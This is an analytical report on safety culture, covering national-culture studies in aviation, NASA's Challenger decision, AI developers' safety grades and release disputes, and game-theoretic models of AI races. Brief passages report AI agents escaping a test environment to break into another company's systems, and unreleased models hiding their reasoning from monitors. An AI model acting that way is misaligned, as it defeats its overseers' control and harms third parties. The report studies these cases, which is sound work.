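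Two later papers used larger samples. Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, studied 13,616 staff in 21 countries and again found that higher uncertainty avoidance went with a poorer safety culture. Tear, Reader and colleagues (2020), in *Safety culture and power*, studied 13,573 staff from 21 national providers. Managers saw their organization's safety culture more favourably than controllers and administrative staff did, and the gap was wider where power distance was high. This supports the explanation that was left in doubt by Southern Europe's results. But the two samples are almost the same size and the papers share most of their authors, so they probably use much of the same data and should not count as independent confirmations.

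### Why hierarchy and unease might matter

Power distance could affect safety by stopping information from moving upwards. Reader and colleagues suggest that a junior controller who notices a supervisor's mistake is more likely to stay silent and leave the discussion to the supervisor in a more hierarchical country. The supervisor then hears fewer objections and may conclude that there are few problems, which would explain why managers give higher scores than their staff.

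The same reluctance could distort the surveys, because criticizing management in a questionnaire also challenges superiors. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* found that staff at local electricity companies in Pakistan rated management better than they rated fellow workers, and attributed this to fear of retaliation, even though the survey was anonymous. If air traffic staff in hierarchical countries held back criticism in the same way, the European surveys would understate the effect of power distance.

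Uncertainty avoidance may weaken safety, though this effect is less obvious because people who dislike uncertainty might be expected to take more care. Reader and colleagues argue that such people do want more rules, but that rules cannot cover every emergency, and staff who rely on them may struggle to improvise. Reporting a mistake also has unpredictable consequences for the employee. An anxious employee can avoid that uncertainty by keeping quiet, even if this puts everyone else in more danger.

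Hofstede also warned against confusing uncertainty avoidance with risk avoidance. People may accept a familiar danger, such as driving fast, but dislike situations where they can't tell what might happen. They may even take a risk to end the uncertainty. *Thrown off track?*, a study of how Asian businesses adjust to shocks, notes that organizations facing uncertainty may act defensively, aggressively or both. An AI executive who can't bear not knowing whether a rival will launch first could order more tests or release the model immediately. Either could be a response to the same discomfort, so a high uncertainty avoidance score does not predict which one the executive will choose.

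It is also too easy to invent an explanation for any result. Reader and colleagues predicted that "masculine" values, which in Hofstede's scheme include competitiveness and material success, would harm safety culture by discouraging collaboration. Yamaç uses the same dimension to argue that masculine values would help nuclear safety culture and feminine values would hinder it. The air traffic data fit the first prediction, with correlations from −0.10 to −0.28. But both arguments sounded reasonable beforehand, so the data matter more than the explanations.

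### Accidents and other industries

Reader and colleagues collected no data on accidents, and they caution that a low score does not mean a provider is unsafe. In 2000, Joseph Soeters and Peter Boer compared accidents in 14 NATO air forces. Air forces from countries with higher power distance and lower individualism tended to lose more aircraft. Aircraft losses are a more direct measure of safety than survey scores, but 14 air forces is a small sample, and richer countries tend to have both lower power distance and more money for maintenance and training.

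Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied what crews said in the cockpit before 172 accidents. Someone raised a concern in all but two of them, so silence alone doesn't explain these accidents. But junior crew members raised fewer concerns at airlines from countries with high power distance. When a country's score on the power distance index was 50 points higher, the odds that a given remark by a junior crew member voiced a concern were about a third lower.

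Captains from these countries were no worse at listening to their juniors. Juniors spoke up less when others ignored or dismissed their concerns, wherever the crew came from. Listening improved after airlines introduced teamwork training in the early 1980s, but only at airlines from countries with low power distance. The training may work less well in cultures where juniors aren't used to correcting their superiors.

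The study includes only flights that ended in accidents, so it cannot show how often a warning prevented one. The researchers assigned each crew the score of the country where its airline was registered, because they did not know the pilots' nationalities.

Surveys of pilots likewise suggest that training does not erase national differences. Robert Helmreich and Ashleigh Merritt, who studied culture in aviation and medicine, found that pilots share a strong professional identity but still differ by country in how they view command and rules. In 2000 Merritt reported on about 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries. After she chose new questions better suited to pilots, the countries' scores correlated with Hofstede's at 0.87 for power distance and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance. Both correlations are high, but the weaker one is for uncertainty avoidance, which Noort and colleagues relied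 on in 2016. Yorio, Edwards and Hoeneveld, in *Safety culture across cultures*, quote Merritt's conclusion that national culture has a "meaningful influence" on pilots beyond that of their occupation.

In *The role of national culture in determining safety performance*, a study of the oil and gas industry, Mearns and Yule (2009) concluded that workers' behaviour and accident rates depended less on basic national values than on whether workers thought managers were committed to safety and how well safety measures worked. Managers can influence both within a few years, but they can do very little about a country's attitude to authority.

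Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which researchers usually use to explain safety differences between nationalities, can be poor predictors of accidents. On a construction project that employed both Danes and Swedes, the Danes had four times the Swedish rate of injuries that caused lost working time, according to Reader and colleagues. Yet Denmark scores lower than Sweden on both power distance and uncertainty avoidance, so a researcher relying on these two dimensions would have expected the Danes to be safer. The original investigators attributed part of the difference to safety law, job stability, training and attitudes.

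### The argument over Fukushima

The best-known attempt to blame an accident on national culture followed the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after a tsunami in March 2011. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the independent commission that investigated the accident for Japan's parliament, wrote a preface to the English version of its 2012 report. He called the disaster "Made in Japan" and listed reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority among its fundamental causes. The Japanese version did not include this passage.

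Gerald Curtis, an American political scientist who studies Japan, objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions, because if everyone in Japan would have acted the same way, nobody in particular is responsible. But the body of the commission's report blames collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and finds that TEPCO and the regulators had known about the tsunami risk for years. The US National Academies also found deficient safety cultures at both TEPCO and its regulator, a criticism of the two organizations rather than of Japan as a whole.

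Curtis has the better argument, because Tohoku Electric, another Japanese company, did better in the same disaster. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre than TEPCO's but stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely. Japan's power distance score is also lower than that of France, which runs far more reactors per person. Reluctance to question authority may still have made TEPCO's mistakes harder to correct, but it can't explain why TEPCO made them when engineers from the same national culture at Tohoku Electric did not. Similar reluctance also exists in many organizations outside Japan.

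### What country averages leave out

Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, published the best-known criticism of Hofstede in 2002. He pointed out that 15 of the 40 countries had fewer than 200 respondents each, and that IBM employees were unusual people in many of the countries. Hofstede had assumed that IBM's staff shared the same organizational and occupational cultures everywhere, so any remaining differences must be national. McSweeney saw no good reason to believe this. A sales office in Pakistan and a factory in Germany could differ for many reasons unrelated to nationality.

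Hofstede replied that the samples only had to be similar enough to compare, not representative of each country's population, and that using a single employer made them more alike. He also argued that the scores agree with many independent measures of national differences, and that nations are imperfect units of culture but often the only ones with data. Merritt's results support Hofstede on the main point, since pilots are very different from computer salespeople but produced a similar ranking of countries. The reply is weaker on causes, because a repeatable score can still reflect a country's wealth or institutions as much as its values.

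Even a perfect country score would be a poor guide to a particular person's values. Answers to Hofstede's questions about hierarchy correlate across national averages but not across individuals within a country, so it makes no sense to calculate one engineer's power distance from them. Yorio and colleagues likewise warn that assuming everyone in a country holds the same values leads to stereotyping. Inferring employees' values from a country score is especially unreliable for AI developers, because they recruit from small groups of highly educated people and often hire from abroad.

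Inferring a firm's culture from its country is risky. In Pakistan's electricity industry, multinational companies had a better overall safety climate than local ones. Researchers who assigned every company the national average would have missed this difference.

Noort and colleagues point out that a ranking of all air traffic providers will keep placing those from countries with high uncertainty avoidance near the bottom, whatever their managers do. To reduce this problem, they propose comparing each organization's score with those of others from countries with similar uncertainty avoidance. For example, one provider might score 3.3 in a group that averages 3.0, while another scores 3.8 in a group that averages 4.0. The first has the lower raw score, but it is above its group's average and may have found practices that others in the group could copy.

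The adjustment is useful for finding good managers, but it could hide danger. If staff in one group of countries report fewer problems, aircraft there may be less safe even under a provider that scores above its group's average, so a regulator would also need the raw score. Applying the method to AI would mean comparing DeepSeek with Moonshot and Z.AI before comparing it with Anthropic, but an average of three firms is a poor standard. Grouping by uncertainty avoidance might not even separate Chinese developers from American ones, since both countries score far below France and Japan.

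### From control rooms to AI releases

The air traffic surveys show how staff see the safety of their workplace, but most of those staff never make a decision like launching an AI model. A controller handles similar traffic every day, follows detailed procedures and can learn from frequent minor incidents. The executive of an AI firm makes a few large decisions with little experience of the harm they might cause, and cannot undo the release of open weights. An AI firm that waits may also lose customers to a rival that takes more risks, which doesn't normally happen to air traffic providers.

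The survey finding most likely to apply to AI developers is the gap between managers and their staff. In a hierarchical firm, an executive may think testers feel freer to object to a release than they do, so national culture could affect the decision through the information that reaches the executive. We still couldn't predict from this what the executive would do with that information, because the same hierarchy might let a cautious founder stop a launch with one message or a reckless founder go ahead without resistance.

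The surveys give little reason to think that national culture explains why Z.AI publishes its weights and Anthropic does not. Uncertainty avoidance, the better predictor in the air traffic data, would, if anything, predict a stronger safety culture in China than in the United States. Power distance would predict the opposite, but it explained less of the variation. Neither dimension has a known relationship to openness.

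There appears to be no comparable survey of AI developers, in which technical staff and managers at leading firms in several countries answer the same questions about safety culture. A 2025 report by the consultancy The Culture Factor covers eight industries, including technology, but most technology workers have nothing to do with releasing AI models. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine-learning researchers for their views on AI governance, including whether researchers should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Their survey measured personal opinions, not what happens inside a firm when a tester objects to a release.

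A survey of AI developers would be harder to run than the European one. Reader and colleagues withheld the countries' names because publishing a low score can lead an organization to hide problems or press staff for favourable answers. They could withhold names with 17 providers, but if a country has only three or four leading AI developers, readers and the firms' own managers could probably guess which firm scored worst, so staff would have less reason to answer honestly.

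## How culture inside a firm affects release decisions

Without a survey of staff at the leading AI developers, researchers have to study these firms' cultures from outside, through published policies, resignations, leaks, and comparisons with organizations that have had disasters. One comparison is with NASA in the 1980s, where engineers and managers came to accept a fault that their design rules did not allow.

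### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. A rubber seal, called an O-ring, had failed in the cold and let hot gas escape through a joint in a booster rocket. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process that led to the launch *normalization of deviance*. People violate a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions they no longer see a violation.

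In the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Their tests on damaged rings showed that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and they noted that each joint had a backup ring. From then on they compared new damage with the tested limit instead of the original design. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot between the two rings, which meant gas had got past the first. They accepted this because the backup had held. A few months later they learned that the first ring in another joint had failed to seal. NASA made the problem a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every flight up to *Challenger*'s last.

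The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, criticized the reasoning behind these approvals. On one flight, gas had burned a ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the engineers designed the beam not to crack.

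On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to fly below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the January 1985 flight. That flight had been damaged, so even the engineers were using a damaged flight as their baseline. NASA managers objected. The engineers could not prove that cold caused the damage, since gas had also got past a ring on one of the warmest flights, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. Engineers now had to show that a flight was unsafe, which reversed the earlier burden of proof.

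Vaughan thought that the managers had followed NASA's procedures and sincerely believed the shuttle would fly safely, not that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, another approval meeting would have done little good, because the people in it would have used the same baseline. AI developers that measure marginal risk from a moving baseline could make a similar mistake.

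### The case for drift in AI firms

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI developers work under the same conditions as NASA did. Competition makes tests that might delay a release look like obstacles. When a model causes no visible disaster, staff take this as evidence that the next one will be safe too. Safety and product teams work in separate parts of the firm, so a worrying result may never reach the person who approves the launch. Firms also write, run and enforce most of their own tests. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed after Boeing employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf.

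A developer could therefore complete every test in its frontier safety framework and still become steadily less safe. The comparison with NASA is imperfect, though, because NASA had a written design standard that a burnt O-ring clearly did not meet. AI developers have few settled standards, so Barkett and colleagues expect ordinary industry practice to become the baseline. That would make drift harder to notice. The lack of standards also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers must first decide what counts as a deviation.

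The paper's historical cases are *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. A study of disasters leaves out any organization that faces competition, secrecy and weak oversight for decades without a catastrophe. The authors call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical" and add that resignations and revised safety policies could also come from firms that are learning.

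They propose three ways to find out:

- Researchers could code each revision of a developer's safety policies and compare the dates with rivals' launches and safety incidents. Normalization predicts looser wording after competitive events, and learning predicts changes that follow new safety evidence.
- They could compare accounts by former employees, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, who both left OpenAI in 2024, and check whether people who left separately describe the same erosion of standards.
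- They could study governments in the same way, to see whether safety commitments erode differently under political pressure than under commercial pressure.

The second test needs to account for who chooses to speak publicly. Staff who think standards have held have little reason to resign in public, so several independent accounts of decline could agree and still be unrepresentative.

OpenAI's response to a security breach in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell drift from learning. The firm's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security, according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations* (2026). This looks like learning, but the firm may have reacted mainly because the damage reached another company.

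Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic admitted that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. It also kept using its strongest models heavily inside the company. A firm that was learning would publish a higher estimate, but NASA's engineers also recorded the O-ring erosion openly and then approved the next flight. It would be more worrying if Anthropic later treated "low" as normal and judged new models only by whether they exceeded it.

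### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the firms in the domains they knew best and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades. It separately scored each firm's whistleblowing policy out of 10, based on 29 features such as anonymous reporting.

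| Developer | Overall grade | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy | Returned the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 5.6 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.AI | D− (0.88) | F | 0.0 | Yes, without the whistleblowing section |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 0.5 | No |
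| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 | No |

The Index also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one passage, but 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ stands for.

Nationality predicts these scores only loosely. The five American-owned firms average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the gap between those averages. Mistral scored lowest even though it is based in the European Union, which has one of the strictest AI laws.

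In their survey answers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said that the staff who handle whistleblowers' reports can investigate senior managers without asking permission, and that their whistleblowing policies cover pressure to compromise safety standards. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies in full. Even a good policy does not guarantee that a firm treats its staff well. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for suppressing dissent in other cases.

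Four of the five firms said they had hired or invited independent organizations to test their best model before release, and Z.AI said it had not. But the question defined independence as having no financial or governance ties to the developer, and some firms applied this definition loosely. Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says payment never depends on the result. OpenAI named more than half a dozen testing organizations but listed only three as having no financial ties to it, two of them government institutes. A firm that took the definition literally might have answered "no" even if it had arranged similar tests.

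OpenAI also disclosed that many of its own teams were already using the model before outside testers finished. This matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released. Z.AI reported that it uses logging and live monitoring, and that it has formal safety requirements for internal use, though they are less strict than those for release. The institute could not verify any of these answers.

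### Why grades depend on disclosure

The institute gave a zero to any feature of a whistleblowing policy that it found no information about. Z.AI scored 0.0 but may have reporting channels that outsiders don't know about. Mistral scored 0.5. It says it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy.

The five firms that returned the survey also have the five highest overall scores. Safer firms may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a firm's score directly, because the Index counts participation as one of its indicators and a firm's answers can earn it credit where other evidence is missing.

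This could penalize Chinese firms for reporting to regulators instead of the public. American developers often make voluntary public commitments, whereas Chinese developers follow government standards and file security assessments with regulators that foreign reviewers may never see. China also has no legal framework for protecting AI whistleblowers, while California requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to reduce this bias, but they still can't give much credit for assessments they haven't seen. DeepSeek received its F before it disclosed its ethics committee in December.

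Disclosure has some value in itself, because employees can quote a published promise to a manager who wants to break it, and the firm will find it harder to abandon unnoticed than a secret policy. But the institute warns that by focusing on documented practices, it may undervalue safety culture. The grades are better evidence of what firms promise and reveal than of how people in a release meeting treat a tester who has doubts.

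### Norms among AI practitioners

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products, most based on interviews. Before 2023, checks for bias or poor documentation often depended on one motivated employee, and some firms told staff mainly to avoid public scandals. More recent studies describe specialized jobs and routine procedures, and some firms now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

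The review also found national differences. German practitioners linked their ethical frameworks to the country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in company decisions, and Norwegians mentioned a tradition of involving users in design. Several studies found that Asian practitioners were enthusiastic about technical progress and less concerned about responsible AI, often in firms that put innovation first. One comparison found that American practitioners worried that data systems would worsen racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected such systems to narrow income gaps between regions.

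The Chinese respondents may have known about the possible harms and expected the benefits to be larger, so their answers don't establish the low awareness that Deng and colleagues infer from them. The evidence is also limited, since only nine of the 161 studies included anyone from Asia. In Europe, the influence of law is hard to separate from that of culture, because practitioners often said they had learned about these issues through the GDPR.

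The evidence that workplace norms matter is somewhat better. Many American and British practitioners first took responsible AI seriously when their employer introduced a policy on it, so management can change what staff notice. But staff may not act differently as a result, because the review found that speed and other business goals often still came first. The studies mostly concern tasks such as fairness testing and explaining a model's outputs. Someone who tests a hiring tool for bias may have no say over whether the firm publishes a frontier model's weights.

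### Disputes over release

Disputes are more revealing because they show which group gets its way when values conflict. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to release the full weights of the company's models, while managers cared more about revenue from the hosted service. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. This account is second-hand, and Alibaba's later return to open weights suggests that the managers did not win permanently.

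Moonshot's staff were similarly divided. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports a conversation in May with unnamed technicians at the company. They said that researchers favoured open weights because of what openness let them build, while the marketing team wanted a closed model because it would bring in more revenue. The article does not include the marketing team's own account. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights that summer, so the researchers' preference prevailed, although the shortage of chips also gave managers a reason to agree.

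The disputes at Alibaba and Moonshot were about revenue, not safety. If Alibaba's managers or Moonshot's marketers had won permanently, their firm would still have looked more cautious from outside. Technical staff at both firms reportedly preferred openness, which suggests that occupation can matter as much as employer. People who see publishing as a normal part of research may regard a closed model as a loss wherever they work.

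At American firms, the known disputes are more often about harm. In January 2026, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination, an allegation Beiermeister denied. The order of events alone doesn't show whether the objection contributed to the firing, but other employees who opposed a launch might still have concluded that it did.

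The largest reported dispute concerns models that OpenAI and Anthropic have not released. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates. The sources described models that were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

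The two dozen sources are a small share of the staff at two large companies, and people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. Mills does not give separate numbers for the two firms, so readers can't tell from the article which has the more cautious culture. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

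Some people have expressed similar fears under their own names. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic the same month. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

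If Coxon is right, awareness of danger does not reliably slow a firm down. Anthropic's staff could believe that the technology is extremely dangerous and therefore want their own firm to build it before a less careful one does. Coxon is only one person and made this judgement while leaving in protest, but few others can compare the two cultures from the inside.

### Who can stop a launch

Staff who object need someone with the power to act. On paper, developers give that power to very different people.

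| Developer | Who could stop a launch | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board | An independent trust can choose directors, up to a majority of the board, but does not approve individual launches |
| OpenAI | Company leadership; a safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company | Leadership can override the firm's internal safety advisers |
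| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | Unclear whether any body can act without executives' agreement |
| Meta | Senior leaders | The safety framework gives the board no power over releases |
| xAI | No defined decision-maker | No advisory or oversight body |
| DeepSeek | Ethics committee, for weights in the upper two tiers | Members come mainly from the firm's own teams |
| Z.AI, Alibaba, Mistral | No published rule | Outsiders can't assess it |

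Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five members with no financial stake in the company. They could replace directors who ignored safety, but that would take much longer than a typical launch decision. OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee, which the company said in 2024 could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board would have little chance of stopping a launch he wanted.

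The Future of Life Institute describes these powers but gives no example of anyone using them to block a launch. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that this has never happened, because a firm has little reason to announce that its committee rejected a model, and a committee can also quietly hold back a model by asking for more tests.

OpenAI's history shows why a board's formal power may not be enough to control releases. In November 2023 its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The episode showed that the board could not enforce a decision that most employees and investors opposed, although it had not been trying to stop a particular model. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so by her account it had no chance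 to block the launch beforehand.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in August 2026 is the closest case to a written rule blocking a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company held the model back because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold and that it would release the model anyway. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first. The public release followed two days later.

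The threshold delayed Astra's release and limited who could use its most dangerous abilities, but it did not prevent the release. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, saying that much of it dated from 2023 and dealt with dangers that were then theoretical. This could have been a sensible update, or OpenAI could have been changing its standard because a product failed to meet it. Either way, OpenAI's leadership had the authority to decide, so no independent committee had to overrule anyone.

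Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is an even less certain example. Anthropic had no plans to release it and described it as one of many exploratory models that it never meant to sell. Without evidence that someone proposed a launch and was refused, it does not count as a blocked release.

The clearest interventions against a developer's own plans have come from the US government. It made Anthropic shut off Fable 5 after launch, through a June order. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) reports that officials also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns. Unlike members of a company's safety committee, these officials did not depend on its executives for their jobs.

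## Whether looser rivals weaken caution: formal models and laboratory experiments

A rival's release can make a developer less cautious about its own releases, even when its staff, the laws it faces and its chip supply stay the same. Economists and philosophers have modeled this pressure, and experimenters have tested parts of it on volunteers playing games for money. Most of the models predict that competition can erode caution, but they differ on whether more rivals make the problem worse and whether one careful firm can make the others more careful.

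### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

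A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here $e$ measures hostility between teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A second parameter, $\mu$, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When $\mu$ is large, teams' capabilities usually differ widely, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

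The model is in equilibrium when no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose there are $n$ teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

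$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to a maximum of 1. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it risks less by dropping precautions. Hostility makes winning more valuable, which has the same effect. The table applies the model's formulas for the chance of disaster with $\mu = 2$.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
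|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These percentages show the model's most surprising result, that information can raise the risk. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to catch up. If every team's capability is public, the leading team also knows how close the runner-up is. The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for the AI industry.

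Suppose the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety level $s$. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. The runner-up prefers to lose if $s(1 - e) \ge s - \Delta$, where $e$ is the hostility between them, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most $\Delta/e$. With a lead of 0.3, that maximum is 0.3 at full hostility ($e = 1$) and 0.6 when hostility is halved.

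Adding teams does not always make the race more dangerous. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

### From one race to repeated releases

This model has one race, and only the winner's precautions matter. But Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all reached users within a few months of each other, and each brought its own risks. Developers also release AI models repeatedly, watch what their rivals do, and choose a release channel as well as a date.

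The model in Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) is closer to this situation. Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its product. Looser restrictions make the product more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest product. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can loosen its restrictions to match that rival's without adding any risk, and it gains customers by doing so. In equilibrium, all developers are equally loose, at a level that depends only on the developer that most wants to win.

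If the AI industry worked this way, a cautious culture would make no difference to a firm's releases as long as one rival was reckless. The releases of 2026 don't fit that prediction, because Anthropic kept vetting users for its least restricted model after Z.AI had published weights. One likely reason is that an unfiltered Mythos would create dangers that GLM-5.3 does not, so Anthropic would add to the total risk by relaxing its restrictions.

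Polborn also disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about how the number of competitors affects caution. In Polborn's analysis, two competitors are the worst case, because a small loosening is less likely to change who wins in a larger field. This holds when the prize is small compared with the harm, but by Polborn's own equilibrium condition, five developers have a stronger incentive to loosen than two once the value of winning exceeds three times the harm a catastrophe would do them. The number of AI firms in a country is therefore a poor predictor of how careful they will be.

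A looser rival can even make a firm wait longer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release now or test for one more period. If the first to release wins a large share of the market, both may release too early. But if their technologies are similar and private testing is imprecise, each would rather let the other release first and learn from what goes wrong. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. That is reasonable for a hosted service, but an open release cannot be withdrawn, so a developer that waits to learn from a rival's disastrous one does so only after the harm is permanent.

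### The unilateralist's curse

Caution can also fail when nobody is greedy or reckless. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Suppose several developers have similar models, and publishing the weights of any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer estimates the net effect with some error and publishes if the estimate is positive. The weights of at least one model become public if even one developer is too optimistic.

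If there are $N$ developers with independent errors, and each has a probability $p$ of wrongly releasing, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

For ten developers with a 10% chance each, this is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If one of them has a looser culture and a 50% chance, the total rises to $1 - 0.9^9 \times 0.5$, or about 81%. If that developer instead becomes perfectly careful, the total falls only to about 61%, so one loose developer can raise the risk much more than one careful developer can lower it.

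The calculation also shows that a single release, even one that nine rivals refused to make, is weak evidence of a reckless culture. Ten firms with identical cultures would still produce a wrongful release most of the time, and the firm responsible might simply have made the largest error. Error is a less plausible explanation when the same firm is repeatedly the first to publish.

The chance of a wrongful release changes when developers share judgements. Suppose all ten developers follow the same outside evaluation. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 65% to 10%, but when it is wrong, all ten release together. If they follow the shared evaluation half the time and judge separately the other half, the chance is about 38%. Real developers read the same research and use many of the same benchmarks, so 65% is probably too high if each developer's chance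 of error really is 10%. But a popular benchmark that misses a danger can raise every developer's chance of error at once.

Developers may also copy each other. If a rival's release was a mistake, a firm that treats it as proof of safety can repeat the mistake.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The most obvious is for developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. They may still disagree, and sharing the details of a dangerous ability can itself be harmful.

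Developers who can't talk to each other could instead require stronger evidence before releasing. Each would estimate the release's value assuming that every other developer has judged it harmful, since that is when its own decision matters most. In one worked example, uncertainty about the true value and errors in estimating it both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should release if its estimate is above 0. The threshold should rise to 0.54 with two developers and to about 1 with four.

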